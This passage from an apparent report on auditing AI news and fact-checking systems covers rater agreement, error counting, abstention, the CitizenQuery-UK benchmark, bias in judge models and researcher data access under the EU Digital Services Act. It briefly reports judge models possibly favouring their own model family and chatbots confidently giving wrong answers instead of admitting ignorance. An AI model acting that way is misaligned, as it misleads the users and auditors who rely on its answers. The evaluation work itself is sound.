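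In the first round, experts who had been right kept their answer about 83% of the time when the model was wrong, and experts who had been wrong switched about 80% of the time when the model was right, so they weren't simply deferring to it. They did better than the reviewers in the study by Si and colleagues, who saw ChatGPT's explanation before reaching their own verdict, whereas the experts had already committed to an answer. Some of the later gains may also have come from looking at the same claims again.

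The method misses errors that the expert and the model share, because it examines only disagreements. Both were wrong on 11.2% of the hidden claims in the first round, and the expert corrected none of them. Reviewing only disagreements also tends to inflate the system's score. Huang and colleagues' own checker scored 84.6% on SciFact, the set of biomedical claims, and an estimated 94.7% after they reviewed the cases where it differed from the benchmark. That review left out the cases where the checker agreed with the benchmark, some of which may also have been wrong.

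A newsroom can use audit-then-score, but it should also review a random sample of agreements along with the disputes, and publish scores against both the original and the revised key. The extra work is manageable. Building and revising the DeepFact benchmark took over 400 expert-hours, but on its test claims the first round took 65.5% of the experts' time and the third round of disputes took less than 6%.

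### Two raters and how much they agree

Two raters should grade each answer separately, without knowing which system wrote it. Some of the answers should come from journalists, which would supply the human baseline that the EBU study lacked. The auditor records both grades before the raters discuss them, and a third person settles any disagreements.

The percentage of grades that match is a misleading measure of agreement when errors are rare. Two raters who each marked a random 5% of answers as serious errors would agree on about 90% of all answers. If two raters each mark 5% and agree on 95% of all answers, Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.47.

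Professional fact-checkers often rate the same claim differently. *“Fact-checking” fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) matched 749 claims that both Snopes and PolitiFact had checked. The two gave the same rating to 69.6% of them, so a system that copied PolitiFact perfectly would have scored about 70% if graded against Snopes.

Most of the 228 differences were less serious than that figure suggests. Lee and colleagues attributed 98 to the rating scales, since Snopes has labels such as "Miscaptioned" that PolitiFact lacks, and 57 to claims that were similar but not identical. Another 59 came from a difference in focus. For example, both organisations found that members of Congress had not received a 21% pay rise, but PolitiFact chose "Mostly False" over "False" because their office budgets had grown. After these adjustments, Lee and colleagues found only one real contradiction.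 This gives much more reason to trust the fact-checkers' findings of fact than their labels, but it covers only the roughly 6.5% of claims that both organisations chose to check. In an earlier study of statements by presidential candidates, which Lee and colleagues cite, fact-checkers agreed on obvious truths and falsehoods but less often on ambiguous statements.

Agreement depends heavily on the kind of claim. *TSVer* (2025) reports a kappa, a measure related to alpha, of 0.77 for claims that people checked against time series. In *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), five medical experts judged the same five claims using the same abstracts, and their agreement stayed low after several rounds of improving the instructions. Agreement varied similarly within NewsBench, where experts had an alpha of 0.83 when classifying types of source, 0.72 on political neutrality and 0.39 on whether a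 factual claim was supported. Many of the factual disputes were about how strictly to read a phrase such as "most states".

An audit can still be useful when agreement between raters is low, but a single score can show less. If two careful people still differ after discussing an item, the auditor should mark it as contested and report results with and without contested items. A system that explains both readings of a contested claim should get full marks.

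### What to count

The ranking of systems can depend on how an audit counts errors. In NewsBench, 42.9% of Grok 4.3's answers contained at least one false claim, compared with 41.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. But the average share of false claims in an answer was higher for Claude, at 4.3%, than for Grok, at 3.6%. Grok's answers contained more claims, so each one had more chances to include an error. The share of answers with an error matters to someone who reads whole answers, while the share of false claims matters to an editor who extracts single facts.

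Neither measure accounts for severity, so a wrong middle initial and a false accusation each count as one false claim. Raters should therefore grade each error as serious or minor, and the auditor should report the two rates separately.

The rules for raters also determine what counts as an error. Wilde and colleagues told their raters to answer "false" only when evidence clearly contradicted a claim, and "true" otherwise, even when the matter was ambiguous. This rule avoids marking models down unfairly, but it lets unsupported claims pass. An audit of honesty needs a third label for claims that nothing in the evidence supports.

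To measure calibration, the auditor calculates the expected calibration error and Brier score for each language and main topic. These estimates are rough for small groups. Among 100 verdicts with a stated confidence of 90%, chance alone can move the share that are correct by about six percentage points either way. To check faithfulness, the newsroom can run the blind certainty test on a sample of summaries and translations.

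Abstention needs four counts:

| | System gives a verdict | System abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence settles the claim | Grade the verdict | Unhelpful |
| Evidence does not settle it | Overreach | Correct |

The bottom row stays empty unless the auditor includes claims that nobody can yet settle, such as a death toll in the first hour after an earthquake. *AbstentionBench* (2025) counts both saying "I don't know" and pointing out a problem in the user's question as abstention. For news, those belong in separate columns. A system that replies that unemployment did not fall by three percentage points has corrected a false premise, and counting this as abstention will hide one of the system's main strengths.

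### When a model does the grading

Human grading is slow, so many auditors use a model as the judge. NewsBench used one to grade about 12,500 answers. On a test set of about 300 claims, its judge of factual accuracy had a macro F1 of 0.69 against the experts' verdicts, and it tended to reject claims that the experts accepted.

The published figures imply that the judge model wrongly rejected about a quarter of the true claims in that test set, but it rejected only about 1% to 4% of all claims in the main study. The test claims were probably much harder than ordinary ones, so the judge's error rate in the main study remains uncertain. An auditor should check a judge model's grades on a random sample of the answers it is grading, including those it marked as correct.

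The judge may also have favored GPT-5.5, because it ran on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 ranked first for factual accuracy, with no false claims in 91.1% of its answers, compared with 75.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro in second place. GPT-5.5 may well be more accurate, but a judge from the same family could also share its mistaken beliefs, despite being able to search the web, or prefer its phrasing. The judge's overall agreement with experts can't rule this out because it combines results for all the models. The auditor would have to compare the judge's errors for each model family or repeat the grading with a judge from another company.

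Using several judges helps less than it seems to, because they can all make the same mistake. *JuryProbe* (2026) gives examples of false claims that all three models on a panel accepted, such as a release date for the film *Pacific Rim* that was two days off. When the same judges were given a trusted reference with the right date, all three rejected the claim. A person who reviews only the panel's disagreements would not have seen it. Judges should therefore always have the reference answer and its evidence, which is another reason to write both first.

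### A public benchmark: CitizenQuery-UK

The Open Data Institute's test of questions about government services illustrates these choices. For *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) collected 2,781 pages from gov.uk, the British government's website. A Qwen model turned them into 22,066 pairs, each with a question and an expected answer, imitating the way people write on public forums. The questions come from imagined people of different ages, incomes, regions and education levels. Three people reviewed 100 of the pairs twice.

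Majithia and colleagues put questions to 11 models. A small Llama model then split each answer into single claims and compared them with the facts in the expected answer:

precision = supported claims ÷ claims in the answer

recall = supported claims ÷ facts in the expected answer, up to a maximum of 1

The score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If the expected answer has ten facts and a model makes 16 claims, 12 of them supported, precision is 0.75, recall is 1 and the score is 0.86. The table shows results for five of the models, tested without examples in the prompt.

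| Model | Mean score | Median score | Abstained | Extra claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.873 | 0.923 | 0.4% | 16.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 0.923 | 0.7% | 8.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.815 | 0.897 | 0.8% | 5.4 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.810 | 0.956 | 0.2% | 14.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.745 | 0.857 | 1.4% | 5.7 |

Llama 3.1 8B, the second model in the table, was also the judge. It ranked third of the 11 models, ahead of several much larger ones, and Majithia and colleagues warn that it may have favoured its own answers.

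The judge may have accepted too many claims as supported in general. For Claude to get its mean score, the judge must have found support for at least 77% of Claude's claims on average, even though Claude's answers contained about 17 more claims than the expected answers had facts. Some of the extra claims were probably repetitions, which can raise recall. Twelve supported claims count as full recall even if they all repeat the same six facts, so the score can miss an important omission. However, Majithia and colleagues compared 100 outputs with human judgement and found only minor differences on whether claims had support.

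The score also doesn't account for how serious an error is. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that Llama 3.1 8B wrongly told a user that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate required a court order. If an answer made 11 correct claims and that one, it could still score 0.96 while sending a parent to court unnecessarily.

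Abstention rates ranged from 0% to 1.4%. These figures are uncertain because the software that detected abstentions mistook about one ordinary answer in 150 for an abstention. The Open Data Institute concludes that AI is "not brave enough" to admit ignorance. The wrong answers support that criticism, but every question had an answer on gov.uk, so the benchmark doesn't test how models behave when no answer exists.

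A newsroom could copy three features of this benchmark: an official source for every answer, a separate count of abstentions, and a fourth set of questions that stays private. The private set guards against leakage. If a model scores 90% on 500 public questions and 84% on 500 private ones of the same difficulty, chance is unlikely to explain the gap, and the model has probably seen the public questions before.

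### Repeat the test, then publish it

The newsroom should repeat the audit on a schedule, for example every three months, and whenever the supplier changes the model, the search tool or the instructions.

Each round needs some repeated questions to measure change and some new ones to limit leakage and keep up with events. Forum AI refreshes about 500 of its prompts every month and keeps most of the rest the same.

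An update is easier to judge if the old and new versions answer the same questions. Suppose the old version makes 41 serious errors in 811 answers and the new one makes 56. If each version answered a separate sample of questions, a rise from 5.1% to 6.9% could easily be chance. With the same questions, the auditor can look at only the answers that changed. If the new version got 30 wrong that the old one got right, and corrected 15 of the old one's errors, a split that uneven would occur by chance only about 4% of the time.

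The published report should give the pass mark, the sampling method, the exact versions and dates, the raters' agreement before discussion, and the number of errors in each group. It should also list the serious errors so that readers can judge the grading. The auditor can release old private questions once new ones have replaced them. If someone shows that a reference answer was wrong, the auditor should correct it publicly and recalculate every system's score, since the mistake may have helped some systems and hurt others. The newsroom also has to correct any published errors the audit finds.

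### Who could audit, and what they can see

Nobody who is able to do this work is entirely disinterested, and those with the fewest conflicts often have the least access.

| Auditor | Conflict of interest | Access |
|---|---|---|
| The newsroom that uses the tool | Has already paid for it and wants it to work | Full logs, if the contract provides them |
| Other publishers | Compete with chatbots for readers | Only what any user can see |
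| Fact-checkers | May sell rival tools or take money from platforms | Only what any user can see |
| Academic and nonprofit researchers | May depend on company funding or goodwill | Some legal rights in the EU |
| Regulators | Governments have a stake in verdicts on their own claims | Legal power to demand data from the largest services |
| Paid assessors | The company under test pays the bill | Whatever the company or the law provides |

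Joint audits can offset some of these conflicts. A publisher and an AI company are biased in opposite directions, so a protocol both accept in advance is more convincing than one either writes alone. Openness also helps. Wilde and colleagues describe the principles behind their neutrality test but keep the full decision charts secret, so outsiders can't check its verdicts on political bias.

Outsiders can learn a lot about an AI system without the company's permission. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) used a web crawler to study when Google's summaries appear, which sources they use and whether their claims match those sources. But a crawler collects only the answers Google gives it, and without Google's logs an auditor can't tell how often real users saw a particular error.

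The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers some rights to such data. Researchers previously depended on voluntary schemes run by the platforms, according to *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) from the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. The Act's strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These now include ChatGPT, which the European Commission designated a "very large online search engine" on 31 August 2026 and which has until January 2027 to comply, according to *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

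Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the designation will require OpenAI to assess the risks its service poses to elections, public debate and media pluralism, and to submit to independent audits. It also means that researchers vetted by a national regulator can request internal data under Article 40(4) to study such risks. Under Article 40(12), other researchers, including those at nonprofits, have a right to data publicly accessible on the service's interface.

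Two limits could matter a great deal for news audits. The designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which had 159.1 million users in the EU, and Vermeulen and Lemoine consider it unsettled how far the duties cover answers the chatbot gives without searching. The term "publicly accessible" data also fits poorly with a service that writes each answer in a private conversation, and it probably does not include what other users saw.

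The European Commission (2025) lists independence from commercial interests, disclosure of funding and adequate data security among the requirements even for public data. Some obvious auditors, such as a publisher that competes with ChatGPT or a company that sells audits, would probably fail the independence requirement.

Qualified researchers can be refused data too. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026) is a team's account of requesting TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. Two members had already taken part in a pilot on how the procedure would work. The refusal came almost four months later and listed problems on five of seven points, including proof of their status as researchers, independence and data security. In May 2026, the European Commission and national regulators were still meeting platforms to help launch the first requests,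 according to the Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026).

Early requests about AI answers have focused on publishers' traffic. The nonprofit AlgorithmWatch asked Google for data on how AI Overviews affect visits to other websites. Reuters' *Italy’s media regulator asks EU to investigate Google AI search tools* (2026) describes a similar concern, which reached Brussels after Italian newspaper publishers complained. The same legal route could also support a request for a random sample of anonymised news questions and answers, which would show how often the summaries are wrong.

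These rights do not cover smaller services, including most of the specialist tools a newsroom might buy, so the contract has to provide access to those. It should require the supplier to keep, for every answer, the question, the time, the model version, the standing instructions, a copy of each page the system retrieved, the stated confidence and the final text. Copies are necessary because web pages change. An auditor who finds a wrong unemployment figure in June can't tell from a link alone whether the system misread the page in March or the statistical office has since revised the figure.
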